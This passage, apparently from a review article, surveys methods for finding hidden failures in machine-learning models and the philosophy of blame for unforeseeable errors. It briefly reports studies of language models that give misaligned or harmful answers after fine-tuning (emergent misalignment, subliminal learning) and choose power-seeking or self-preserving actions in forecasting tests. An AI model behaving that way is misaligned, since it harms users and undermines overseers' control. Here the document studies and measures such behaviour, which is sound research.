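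The skin-lesion result is more encouraging. Nearly half of the harmless lesions had a brightly coloured patch beside them, which made those images easy to classify. GEORGE separated the images without a patch, and in 70% of runs it also found a cluster made up mostly of lesions that doctors had needed a biopsy to diagnose.

d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, search for one region of high error at a time instead of dividing up all the data. Let x_i be the features of example i and ℓ_i the model's loss on it. A spotlight with centre μ and sharpness τ gives each example the weight

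k_i = max(1 − τ|x_i − μ|², 0)

The software moves and resizes the spotlight to make the weighted average loss as large as possible:

Σ k_i ℓ_i / Σ k_i, subject to Σ k_i ≥ S

Without the minimum size S, the spotlight would shrink to the single worst example, which is often just a labelling mistake.

In tests on a network that guessed gender from faces, the spotlights picked out faces in profile, young children, shadowed faces, black faces in poor light and Asian faces, although the method had no labels for any of these. They also showed that a product-review model trained on English text classified Spanish reviews as negative. The results for chest X-rays and a question-answering model were ambiguous. Each spotlight covered at least 2% of the examples, because much smaller ones did not show a recognisable pattern. A combination of features that occurs once in 10,000 cases would therefore be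 far too rare for this method to find.

Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, also try to describe the failure in words. They convert each image into a list of numbers with CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and train a simple classifier on these numbers to predict which images the original model gets wrong. The classifier separates right from wrong answers with a flat boundary, and the direction perpendicular to that boundary leads from easy images to hard ones. Because CLIP places captions in the same space as images, they can then pick the caption that lies furthest in the hard direction.

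In a test on a model that guessed age from faces, old women and young men were the hard groups. They made up 33% of the data but 89% of the images that the method flagged. In another test, the researchers removed most examples of one type from each of 20 categories, such as most beavers from "aquatic mammals". The method's top caption named that type in 80% of categories. This was easier than naming an unknown failure because the method chose among five captions, one of which was always correct.

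### How many planted failures the searches find

Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, compared four search methods on models with several planted failures. They generated simple pictures of shapes and trained networks to say whether each picture contained a square. They deliberately mislabelled some combinations, such as pictures with both a square and a circle, so that the networks were almost always wrong on those and almost always right elsewhere. They then repeated the test with photographs from COCO. The table gives percentages.

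| Method | Planted failures found, shapes | False findings, shapes | Planted failures found, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43 | 3 | 9 |
| Spotlight | 79 | 9 | 14 |
| Domino | 64 | 7 | 38 |
| PlaneSpot | 88 | 2 | 48 |

PlaneSpot, the researchers' own method, compresses a network's features to two dimensions before clustering. Even PlaneSpot missed about half of the planted failures in photographs, although the test on photographs was more lenient than the one on shapes. For shapes, the groups a method returned had to consist of at least 80% failing images and together contain at least 80% of the failing images. For photographs, both thresholds were 50%.

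The researchers could count false findings only for the shapes. A network trained on photographs probably has natural weaknesses as well as the planted ones, so an unexpected finding might be real. The low rates of false findings for shapes may be underestimates, because the researchers calculated them only where a method had found at least one planted failure.

Most methods did worse when a model had several failures or when a failure depended on a more specific combination of features. They often merged different failures into one group. These results are discouraging for finding failures on rare combinations of features. Natural failures may be even harder to find, because a model rarely gets every case of a kind wrong.

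Looking at the groups can also mislead people. Suppose a model is right about 90% of photographs that show zebras with people. A search for errors may return only the other 10%, so the model appears to always fail on such photographs. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) tested how people interpret these groups. Even when a description fitted most images in a group, the model did not necessarily do badly on all images that fitted it. People also drew different conclusions from the same group. A developer should therefore treat the description as a hypothesis and test it on newly collected images.

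### Language models that name the shortcut

Newer software automates the hypothesis as well as the test. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, use one language model to find shortcuts in another model that classifies text. The process has four steps:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns as short pieces of code, such as a rule that checks for "never" or "no".
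2. The software runs each rule on the training data and keeps those that are linked to an answer in two separate parts of the data.
3. A language model edits examples to remove the pattern but keep the meaning, and a second one checks the edits.
4. The software measures how much each edit changes the classifier's probability for the linked answer.

The last step tests which correlations in the data the model uses as shortcuts. On MultiNLI, where negation correlates with the contradiction label, the process kept ten patterns. BERT relied on nine of them, and RoBERTa, a similar model with more extensive pretraining, relied on six. One pattern was very strongly correlated with its label in the data (an odds ratio of 10), but neither model relied on it.

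For online comments, Ravuru and Srivastava found rules that covered six of the eight labelled identity groups, all except men and women. The most predictive single words were all insults and identified none of the eight groups. Retraining BERT's final layer on groups balanced using the rules raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, compared with 70.1% in earlier work that used hand-labelled groups.

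They also tested for false alarms on film reviews, where words such as "wonderful" are proper evidence of a positive opinion. The process confirmed none of the 13 patterns it could test. This result is reassuring, but it comes from a single training run. The editor also had to preserve each review's opinion, so it presumably replaced one positive word with another, which would leave the classifier's answer unchanged.

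People checked 100 accepted edits for MultiNLI and judged that 94 had preserved the correct answer. An edit can still change other things, such as sentence length, and the software often removes several patterns at once, so the measured effect is an upper limit on the effect of each pattern. The software also can't find shortcuts that are hard to write as a simple rule, such as writing style or topic.

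### Explanations of individual decisions

Explanation tools try to show what a model relied on after it has made a decision. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested three kinds:

- Feature attribution colours the pixels that most affected the answer.
- Concept activation measures how much a concept chosen by the user, such as stripes, contributes to an answer.
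- Training-point ranking lists the training images that most influenced the decision.

In one task, models estimated a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray. The researchers added a hospital tag to every training image of a child before puberty, so that the tag predicted this answer. In other versions, they used stripes or a blurred background instead. They counted a model as relying on one of these features if adding it to other images switched more than 85% of the model's answers to the class linked with that feature. For comparison, they trained normal models that did not rely on the feature.

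When the X-ray contained the tag, the colour maps of the faulty model usually highlighted it. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, these maps scored between 0.65 and 0.81 against an ideal map that marked only the tag. But maps of the normal model, which ignored the tag, scored between 0.46 and 0.61, so an auditor could easily have concluded that the normal model was faulty too. None of the attribution methods reliably detected the blurred background.

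An auditor who doesn't suspect the tag may inspect only X-rays without one, where a map has no tag to highlight. On such images, the maps from three of the four attribution methods differed rather a lot between the faulty and the normal model (similarity of 0.35 to 0.39), so the shortcut affected the maps even when the tag was absent. But an auditor would need a normal model to see the difference, and could then use that model instead of the faulty one.

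Concept activation raised fewer false alarms. When the user asked about them, it detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. It gave no warning about concepts the user had not thought of.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For a faulty model, the median answer was 4 without explanations and 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation, so the explanations made people more cautious but did not lead them to reject the model. When the researchers told participants about possible spurious features, the median fell to 2 with concept activation explanations and stayed at 3 with the other two kinds.

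*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanation tools may work even when the spurious feature is unknown, and proposes a way to compare all types of tool on this task. The two papers need not conflict, because an explanation can contain information about a shortcut that a person looking at one model would miss.

### Internal features

Since then, many researchers have moved from explaining single decisions to mapping the concepts inside a model. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the model's internal activity as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Ideally, each entry stands for one concept, such as a profession or a refusal to answer. A developer could then look for entries that affect the decision but should not.

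In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) think this could eventually predict failures, but explain why current results are not dependable enough. The dictionary depends on the data used to build it. In one case they cite, a feature linked to refusals in chats did not carry over to ordinary web text. Changing a feature can also affect several behaviours, or have different effects on similar inputs.

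One example is a translation model whose training data contain male doctors but no female doctors or other men. A neuron that responds to "doctor" and one that responds to "male" would behave identically on these data. The first could be evidence of bias, while the second might only mark grammatical gender. To tell them apart, a researcher needs a sentence about a female doctor or a man in another job. Researchers who look inside a model therefore still need unusual test cases.

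Lee and colleagues also cite successes. In one, researchers used sparse autoencoders to improve how a model handled regular expressions, a notation for text patterns in computer code. They could easily check the improvement because they knew which behaviour they wanted to change.

### Removing an unknown correlation during fine-tuning

*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) presents GRASP, a method that looks for a spurious factor in the changes that fine-tuning makes to a model. GRASP needs no label for the factor and only one dataset, whereas STIFLE, described earlier, compares several.

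Each training example pushes the parameters in some direction. The researchers assume that this push g_i has a part shared by all examples, such as a malicious tone, and a part that teaches the task:

g_i = α_i A + t_i

Here A is the shared direction, α_i is its strength in example i, and t_i is the task part. Suppose each of 1,000 examples contributes one unit to A and one unit to the task, with the task units spread evenly over 25 other directions. A receives 1,000 units and each task direction receives 40. A is then the strongest single direction in the total change, and singular value decomposition, a standard calculation, can find it.

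The researchers prove a lower bound on how well the direction they find matches the true one, where 1 is a perfect match:

match ≥ 1 − 2m / (a√r) − sampling error

In this formula, a is the average strength of the shared factor, m is the strength of the average task push, and r is the number of directions the task is spread over. If a is five times m and r is 25, the match is at least 0.92 before sampling error.

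GRASP then discards the first fine-tuned model and trains again from the original. At every step it removes the part of the update that lies along the suspect direction. The model keeps what it had already learned in that direction but doesn't learn to rely on it more.

On the insecure-code data that cause emergent misalignment, GRASP removed all measured misalignment from a 32-billion-parameter model and kept 98% of its performance on the coding task. A smaller model trained on bad medical advice gave about a fifth as many misaligned answers with GRASP as without it. Training on financial advice from Reddit shifted a model's answers on unrelated political topics to the right, and GRASP cut that shift by more than half.

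These are strong results for a method that does not require developers to know the factor. But the method assumes that the factor is present in every example and stronger than the task. If that assumption is wrong, the calculation still returns a strongest direction, which may be part of the task itself, so Gilligan-Lee and colleagues advise developers to inspect it. A chest drain that appears in only some X-rays fits the assumption less well than a tone that runs through a whole dataset.

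### Forecasting rare behaviour

A test with no failures gives only an upper limit on the failure rate, by the rule of three. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from the same test by measuring how close each query came to causing a failure. A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so they define a query's elicitation probability p as the chance that one answer shows the unwanted behaviour. If a model refuses a query 999 times out of 1,000 and shows the unwanted behaviour once, the query would probably pass a single test, but its p is 0.001.

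Let Q(n) be the value that the top 1/n of queries exceed, which is roughly the highest p to expect among n queries. The researchers use a result from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events. If the tail of the distribution has a common form, the transformed score −ln(−ln Q(n)) rises in a straight line with ln n. This is equivalent to

−ln Q(n) = K · n^(−d)

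for two constants K and d. The researchers estimate the line from the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger n.

Suppose the highest probability of a harmful answer, Q, is one in a million among 100 queries and one in 10,000 among 1,000 queries. Then −ln Q falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2, when the number of queries grows tenfold. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase, the forecast for Q is 0.2% among 10,000 queries and 1.7% among 100,000. A developer could forecast the risk even though no answer in the test had been harmful.

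The researchers tested this with requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to make forecasts for up to 90,000. The forecast of the highest probability was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores.

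Some forecasts were much worse. The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% describe the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because it is quick to compute. In a smaller, more realistic test, the researchers sampled many complete answers and looked for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. They predicted whether any query would produce the keyword with a probability above one half, and were correct 75% of the time.

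They also forecast whether a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions in multiple-choice questions when given up to 90,000 standing instructions. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average. The error was 0.14 when no instruction in the sample had raised the probability above one half, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

The method assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, but Jones and colleagues point out that attackers adapt and users find new applications. The forecast line can also miss a sudden jump. If only queries with one very rare combination of features cause a failure, a small sample will probably contain none of them, and the other queries would not reveal the danger. The researchers' largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many queries as the sample, whereas popular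 systems receive billions of queries.

### What each method must know in advance

All of these methods need some information about the failure or about the data in which it will appear.

| Method | What the user needs in advance | What it can easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| OOD detection | Features that separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs | Unusual inputs that the network represents as ordinary |
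| Subgroup search | Correctly labelled test cases that include the failing subgroup | Subgroups with very few cases |
| UNMASK | Text in which a simple rule can describe the shortcut | Style, topic and other complex patterns |
| Explanation tools | A suspected feature and inputs that contain it | Features nobody suspects, and diffuse ones such as blur |
| GRASP | A spurious factor that runs through the dataset and outweighs the task | Correlations found in only some examples |
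| Forecasting | A defined behaviour and a sample of future queries | New kinds of query and sudden jumps |

The chest drain example shows how much these requirements differ. A subgroup search could in principle find the problem even if nobody had thought of drains, though a radiologist would still have to notice that the failing images showed no drains. An explanation tool would be more useful after that, to check whether the model relies on drains. If the hospital had tested the model only on patients who already had drains, the search would have had no failing cases to group.

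## The argument that some errors cannot be anticipated

Each detection method in the previous section works only if someone already knows something about the failure or has data that contain it. Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023), in *Learning to Live with Strange Error*, argue that for one class of errors nobody is in that position. The two philosophers think this affects both how far people should believe a model and whom they can blame for the harm it does. Their argument has five steps:

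1. How far a model's judgement deserves belief depends on what its errors are like, as well as how often it makes them.
2. Learned models sometimes make errors that are radically unlike human ones.
3. Nobody can foresee what these errors will be or how large.
4. People deserve blame only for harm they could have foreseen, or would have foreseen if they had not neglected to find out.
5. Some harm may therefore occur for which nobody deserves blame, and the victims need another way to get compensation.

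### What an error rate leaves out

Rathkopf and Heinrichs first argue against reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that is usually right. They imagine an oncologist who judges a patient eligible for chemotherapy and a medical AI that, given the same data, judges her ineligible. The oncologist has been right in 950 of 1,000 cases and the AI in 990. If only these rates matter, the AI's judgement is better justified.

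On these figures, believing the AI is a good bet. If the two make their mistakes independently, they will disagree about 59 times in 1,000, and the AI will be right in about 84% of the disagreements. But the overall rates may not apply to this patient. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 patients had a rare combination of features, and eight of the AI's ten errors were among them:

| | All 1,000 patients | The 20 with the rare combination |
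|---|---|---|
| Oncologist right | 950 | 19 |
| AI right | 990 | 12 |

If the new patient also has this combination, the oncologist will be right in about 93% of disagreements. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) says it is hard to establish whether doctors or models are more reliable, partly because one must choose whether to compare them over a whole population, a local community, a protected group or the patients with one disease.

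A reliabilist could accept all this and use the error rate for the right group of patients. Rathkopf and Heinrichs think that even this rate would leave something out, and they borrow an example from a recorded talk that the philosopher Paul Humphreys gave in 2020. A man called Roger looks at photographs and says which ones show cubes. He is almost always right, but occasionally he calls a cube a hippopotamus. Humphreys thinks that a mistake this strange would undermine our confidence that Roger's beliefs about cubes are well justified. Rathkopf and Heinrichs conclude that the same applies to a neural network, and that no error rate fully measures how far its judgements deserve belief.

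Not everyone will share this reaction, because if Roger is right 999 times in 1,000, his next answer to a similar photograph is equally likely to be right whether his one mistake was "hippopotamus" or "box". The hippopotamus answer matters more as evidence about his method. Someone who mistakes a cube for a box is probably looking at its shape, while someone who calls it a hippopotamus may be using a different cue that happened to work on these photographs, so his accuracy may not carry over to others. Read this way, the example illustrates the risk of distribution shift and supports the first step of the argument.

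Rathkopf and Heinrichs add that people rarely need to think about this when they judge each other. We know roughly what mistakes a human expert makes because we make similar ones, so an error rate is usually a fair summary. We don't have that knowledge about a model.

*In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán 2025) replies to Humphreys. Durán agrees that rare but serious errors are a real challenge, but he worries that withdrawing trust after a single one would demand more certainty than any theory of knowledge can provide. He suggests running the algorithm again under similar conditions. If the error recurs, it is probably systematic, and users should find out which of their reasons for trusting the algorithm was at fault. For example, a face-recognition system that fails on people in surgical masks may still be reliable for uncovered faces, so users can suspend their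 trust in it for masked faces only.

Rerunning the model, as Durán advises, is of little use for most image classifiers, because a trained network normally gives the same answer to the same image every time. His other advice is sensible, but it mostly applies after users have seen the error. It also does not refute Rathkopf and Heinrichs's more modest claim, since he accepts that the quality of a model's outputs matters as well as the number that are correct.

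### The two conditions for a strange error

Rathkopf and Heinrichs call an error strange if it meets two conditions:

- Subtlety: the error results from a change to the input that people do not notice or think irrelevant to the task.
- Radicality: the result would strike people as radically wrong if they knew the correct answer.

Adversarial examples, which are deliberately altered inputs, involve subtle changes, but the errors they cause need not be radical. If an invisible change makes a network confuse two similar breeds of terrier, the picture is an adversarial example but the error is not strange. Strange errors can also happen without an attacker. Rathkopf and Heinrichs cite ImageNet-A, the collection of unaltered natural photographs that networks misclassify. A "change to the input" therefore has to include ordinary differences between pictures.

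The chest-drain failure meets the first condition more clearly than the second. A radiologist would consider the absence of a drain irrelevant to whether a lung has collapsed. But radiologists also overlook small collapses, so the error would not seem bizarre. Many of the failures in earlier sections are also ordinary mistakes with causes that are alien to people.

Rathkopf and Heinrichs imagine a network that chooses among hundreds of neurological diagnoses and mistakes a brain tumour for meningitis because of some inscrutable pattern in a scan. A doctor might find this less outlandish than calling a cube a hippopotamus, since both illnesses can cause headaches and seizures. Whether an error counts as radical depends on who is judging and what they compare it with.

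### Why such errors are hard to foresee

A network may rank the possible answers very differently from the way a person would, which makes its wrong answers hard to guess. People usually expect near misses, such as mistaking a hippopotamus for an elephant, but the network's second choice may be one no person would have considered. It is also hard to guess which inputs will cause an error, because the error depends on a subtle difference that people cannot see or would dismiss. Rathkopf and Heinrichs conclude that anticipating the nature and size of strange errors is practically, though not logically, impossible.

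They consider a remedy that Humphreys had suggested, which is to accept only models whose errors stay within a limit. Let g(X) be the model's answer to input X, let T(X) be the correct answer, and let D be a measure of how different two answers seem to experts in the field. The requirement is

D(g(X), T(X)) ≤ δ for every input X

where δ is a threshold on which the experts agree. If they put "elephant" at a distance of 1 from "hippopotamus" and "cube" at a distance of 10, a threshold of 3 would permit the first confusion and forbid the second.

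Rathkopf and Heinrichs raise two objections. First, nobody can know that a model meets the requirement, because it covers every possible input and testers can try only some. By the rule of three, strange errors may still occur in use even after thousands of tests without one. Randomized smoothing, described earlier, can show that small changes to a particular input won't change the model's answer, but not that the answer was right.

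The second objection is that the requirement could exclude the more accurate model. Suppose model A makes ten errors in 1,000 cases, one of them strange, and model B makes 30 ordinary errors. If an ordinary error does one unit of harm and a strange one does c units, A causes 9 + c units and B causes 30. A is the better choice unless a strange error does more than 21 times as much harm as an ordinary one. A limit on strangeness does not account for this comparison, so it makes sense only where strange errors would be exceptionally harmful.

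### Buckner's theory of artefacts

Rathkopf and Heinrichs allow that strange errors might become predictable if researchers had the kind of theory that Buckner (2020) calls for in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*. Researchers had been debating whether the faint patterns behind adversarial examples are noise or, as Ilyas and colleagues argue, real and useful features of the data. Buckner proposes a third possibility, that some of them are artefacts. An artefact is a systematic, reproducible pattern that arises from the interaction between an instrument and the world, like the flare a camera lens adds to a photograph of the sun.

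An artefact can mislead people who do not know its cause, but people who understand it can learn from it. A listener who does not know about the Doppler effect may think that a train's horn changes its note as the train passes. Weather forecasters use the same effect to measure how fast rain is approaching.

Buckner's mathematical example is the Gibbs phenomenon. A Fourier series approximates a signal by adding up smooth waves, and the sum overshoots where the signal jumps. Adding more waves squeezes the overshoot closer to the jump, but its height never falls below about 9% of the jump. The overshoot helps someone who wants to know when a heartbeat occurs, but it gives a wrong and possibly dangerous reading to someone measuring the heart's voltage to set a pacemaker.

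Early image-generating neural networks left a faint checkerboard pattern in their pictures. Researchers traced this artefact to the step size in one of the network's operations, and could then predict when it would appear and reduce it. Buckner wants similar explanations for the features that make classifiers fragile. He recommends sorting these features into kinds, finding out which designs and data produce each kind, and analysing the same data with many different methods. A feature that appears with every method is less likely to be an artefact.

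That last test may be hard to apply. Different networks often fail on the same images, so a feature they share could still be an artefact of how people currently build and train them. Buckner acknowledges that researchers who don't know which design choices produce a feature don't know which ones to vary.

### The grue problem

Buckner connects this project with a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman called the new riddle of induction. An object is "grue" if it is green before some future date, say 1 January 2030, or blue after it. Every emerald that anyone has examined is both green and grue, so these observations fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the two hypotheses make different predictions for 2030. Everyone expects green emeralds, and the puzzle is to say what justifies this.

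The date in the definition of "grue" is no reason to reject the word, because whether a definition mentions a date depends on which words we start with. If "bleen" means blue before 2030 or green after it, someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" could define "green" as "grue before 2030 and bleen afterwards". Goodman concluded that we prefer "green" only because it is established in our practice. Another philosopher, W. V. Quine, replied that evolution had shaped us to notice features that were useful for prediction. This gives us some reason to trust the features that seem natural to us, but it doesn't show that unnatural ones are useless.

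A network trained on X-rays could similarly learn to detect either a collapsed lung or the drain used to treat it. Both rules fit the training examples almost equally well and give different answers only on new cases.

*The strangest error*, a post on the website of HLRS, the supercomputing centre in Stuttgart, uses Goodman's riddle to argue against Buckner. The post argues that a theory of artefacts would have to predict, without running the model, which artefacts will occur. That would require a justified general rule for telling which patterns will continue to hold, and such a rule would solve the riddle. Anyone who thinks the riddle can't be solved should therefore not expect a theory of artefacts. The post predicts that whenever developers eliminate one strange error, another will develop.

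This is a good objection to a theory meant to identify every artefact in advance. It does not rule out more limited theories, because no science has solved the riddle of induction and many still make reliable predictions. For example, researchers explained the checkerboard pattern without a general theory of induction. Developers also don't need to predict errors without running the model, since they can run it on as many test inputs as they like before releasing it.

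### Whether radical errors need many possible answers

Rathkopf and Heinrichs doubt that a model can be radically wrong when it only detects whether a disease is present, because its only possible errors are missing the disease and reporting it when it is absent. If they are right, their argument doesn't apply to many medical systems, including those that check only for a collapsed lung.

But a yes/no answer usually comes with a probability, which can be far off. In the COVID-19 experiment of DeGrave and colleagues, swapping a text marker multiplied one healthy patient's predicted odds of having the disease by about a million. A change of that size turns odds of 1,000 to 1 against into 1,000 to 1 in favour. *High-reward, high-risk technologies?* describes a similar danger studied by Finlayson and colleagues, in which an attacker alters a few pixels of a medical scan to make a network wrongly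 detect cancer.

The standard loss for classifiers already measures errors of this kind. It is −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. A low-confidence mistake with p = 0.4 has a loss of 0.9, while a high-confidence one with p = 0.000001 has a loss of 13.8. If radicality includes extreme confidence in a plainly wrong answer, strange errors can occur in yes/no tasks too, and the argument covers more systems than Rathkopf and Heinrichs thought.

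### Whether people make strange errors

Rathkopf and Heinrichs claim only that normal people under favourable conditions do not make errors as alien as Roger's. Buckner cites two experiments that make the contrast less sharp. Elsayed and colleagues altered images in ways that fooled people who saw them only briefly, for example by making a cat look like a dog. Zhou and Firestone showed people adversarial images and asked them to pick the label a computer would choose. The participants did much better than chance.

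The first result fits the claim, because a brief glance is not a favourable condition. The volunteers who counted animals' legs for Vo and colleagues also made few mistakes once they had enough time. The second result weakens the claim more, because it means people can sometimes guess a network's strange answer. But the volunteers who made those guesses chose from a list while looking at the odd image, which is much easier than predicting an error before anyone has seen the input.

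*Beyond Epistemia* (2026) warns against idealising human judgement. People also reason from correlations alone and express too much confidence, and their reliability often comes from written records, replication and review by others. The comparison should therefore be between a doctor with colleagues and a model with comparable checks. Human perception also produces strange errors, such as optical illusions, but people have had centuries to learn about them. This familiarity is a better basis for contrasting human and model errors than the idea that human errors are never strange.

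### Whether past discoveries count against the argument

Auditors have found many failures that nobody had predicted, including the reliance on chest drains. ImageNet-A shows that testers can use one network's errors to predict which pictures another will misclassify. Buckner notes that different networks often give an adversarial example the same wrong label, so testers can sometimes predict that label too. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that strange errors are practically impossible to anticipate.

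Rathkopf and Heinrichs could reply that their claim concerns only the errors nobody has found yet. But then no discovery could count against it. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that, at any given time, some serious errors remain that nobody could reasonably have been expected to find. The experiments on subliminal learning support this weaker claim, because a careful reviewer who read lists of numbers in 2024 would have had little reason to suspect that training on them could make a language model give harmful advice.

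Other errors are unforeseen only because nobody consulted the people who could have predicted them. Durán describes a patient whom the American software NarxCare wrongly flagged for drug misuse because prescriptions for her pets were recorded under her name. A pharmacist or a vet could probably have warned the developers.

In *From Hallucination to Reliability*, a later paper by one of the two philosophers, Rathkopf (2025) describes errors that researchers can anticipate without a general theory. His example is AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins and other molecules. The model sometimes wrongly predicts a compact structure for a stretch of protein that has no fixed shape. Nobody can trace such an error to a particular parameter, but biologists know that these stretches are usually loose and exposed to their surroundings. The developers therefore made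 the system favour candidate structures with more exposed parts. The system also gives each part of its prediction a confidence score, and tests on proteins outside the training data showed that low scores identify the stretches with no fixed shape.

His second case is SEEDS, a weather model that produces hundreds of possible forecasts at once. In a typical set of 512, one physically impossible forecast can change the estimated chance of rain by at most about 0.2 percentage points. This protection depends on errors being rare and not occurring together. It would fail if all the forecasts shared a fault, as copies of a classifier do when they have learned the same shortcut.

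Ramón Alvarado objects that rigorous use of a model requires knowing how and why it fails. Rathkopf replies that it is enough to know the conditions under which errors occur and to have independent knowledge of the subject. He accepts that a reliable procedure may be impossible where such independent knowledge is lacking. Radiologists have this knowledge for collapsed lungs, but a city that screens welfare applications has much less, since its staff may disagree about which applications deserve investigation.

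### Blame and compensation

Philosophers usually hold that people are culpable for a harm only if they knew, or should have found out, that their action would probably cause it. A doctor who harms a patient by relying on outdated advice, for example, may be to blame for not having read the newer research. Rathkopf and Heinrichs argue that developers cannot be blamed in this way for strange errors, because nothing they could have done would have revealed the errors.

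If the weaker version of their claim is right, this excuse is valid only until the error becomes known. Before 2019, a developer might have been forgiven for not checking whether a lung model relied on chest drains. Since Oakden-Rayner and colleagues published their results, a developer who doesn't check has neglected something easy to find out.

Rathkopf and Heinrichs still assign some responsibility to developers and hospitals. People who test a model carelessly are to blame for the ordinary errors they miss. People who know that strange errors exist must also allow for them when deciding where to use a model, even though they cannot say what the errors will be. Patients may need to hear about the risk before they consent, and anyone who conceals it is to blame if harm follows. Rathkopf and Heinrichs therefore think someone will probably bear some blame, which softens their earlier statement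 that no one can be blamed for some harms. The two claims are compatible if a hospital can be at fault for how it used a model but not for the particular error the model made.

Later writers on medicine divide the duties in similar ways. *Responsible use of AI and robotics in medicine*, a German article for ear, nose and throat specialists, holds that doctors must learn a system's limits and explain its uncertainties to patients, but are not responsible for malfunctions that they could not foresee or influence. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) makes a model's developers and the authorities that use it responsible for showing that it is reliable, because the people it is used to judge seldom have the expertise to do so.

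Patients may want a physician to be responsible when AI is used in their care. In *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, one patient said, "There has to be a physician behind it." The physicians in that study agreed that they were ultimately responsible, but pointed out that they do not control how the systems work. Often no single company controls this either. One firm may train a general model, another may adapt it for medicine, and a hospital may put it into use, so it can be hard to say whose decision led to harm.

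For these reasons, Rathkopf and Heinrichs recommend compensation that does not require finding someone at fault, alongside continued efforts to hold careless people liable. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* similarly favours shared strict liability, under which those responsible for a product pay for the harm it causes even if they were not at fault.

A compensation fund would require only a rough estimate of how often strange errors do harm, not a prediction of what the next one will be. If such errors caused one injury in 100,000 uses of a tool and the average payment were €200,000, a charge of €2 per use would cover the payments. The rate is hard to estimate before the tool has been in use for long. After 10,000 tests without an injury, it could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, which would require a charge of €60 per use. The fund would therefore have to start with a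 cautious charge and adjust it as claims came in.
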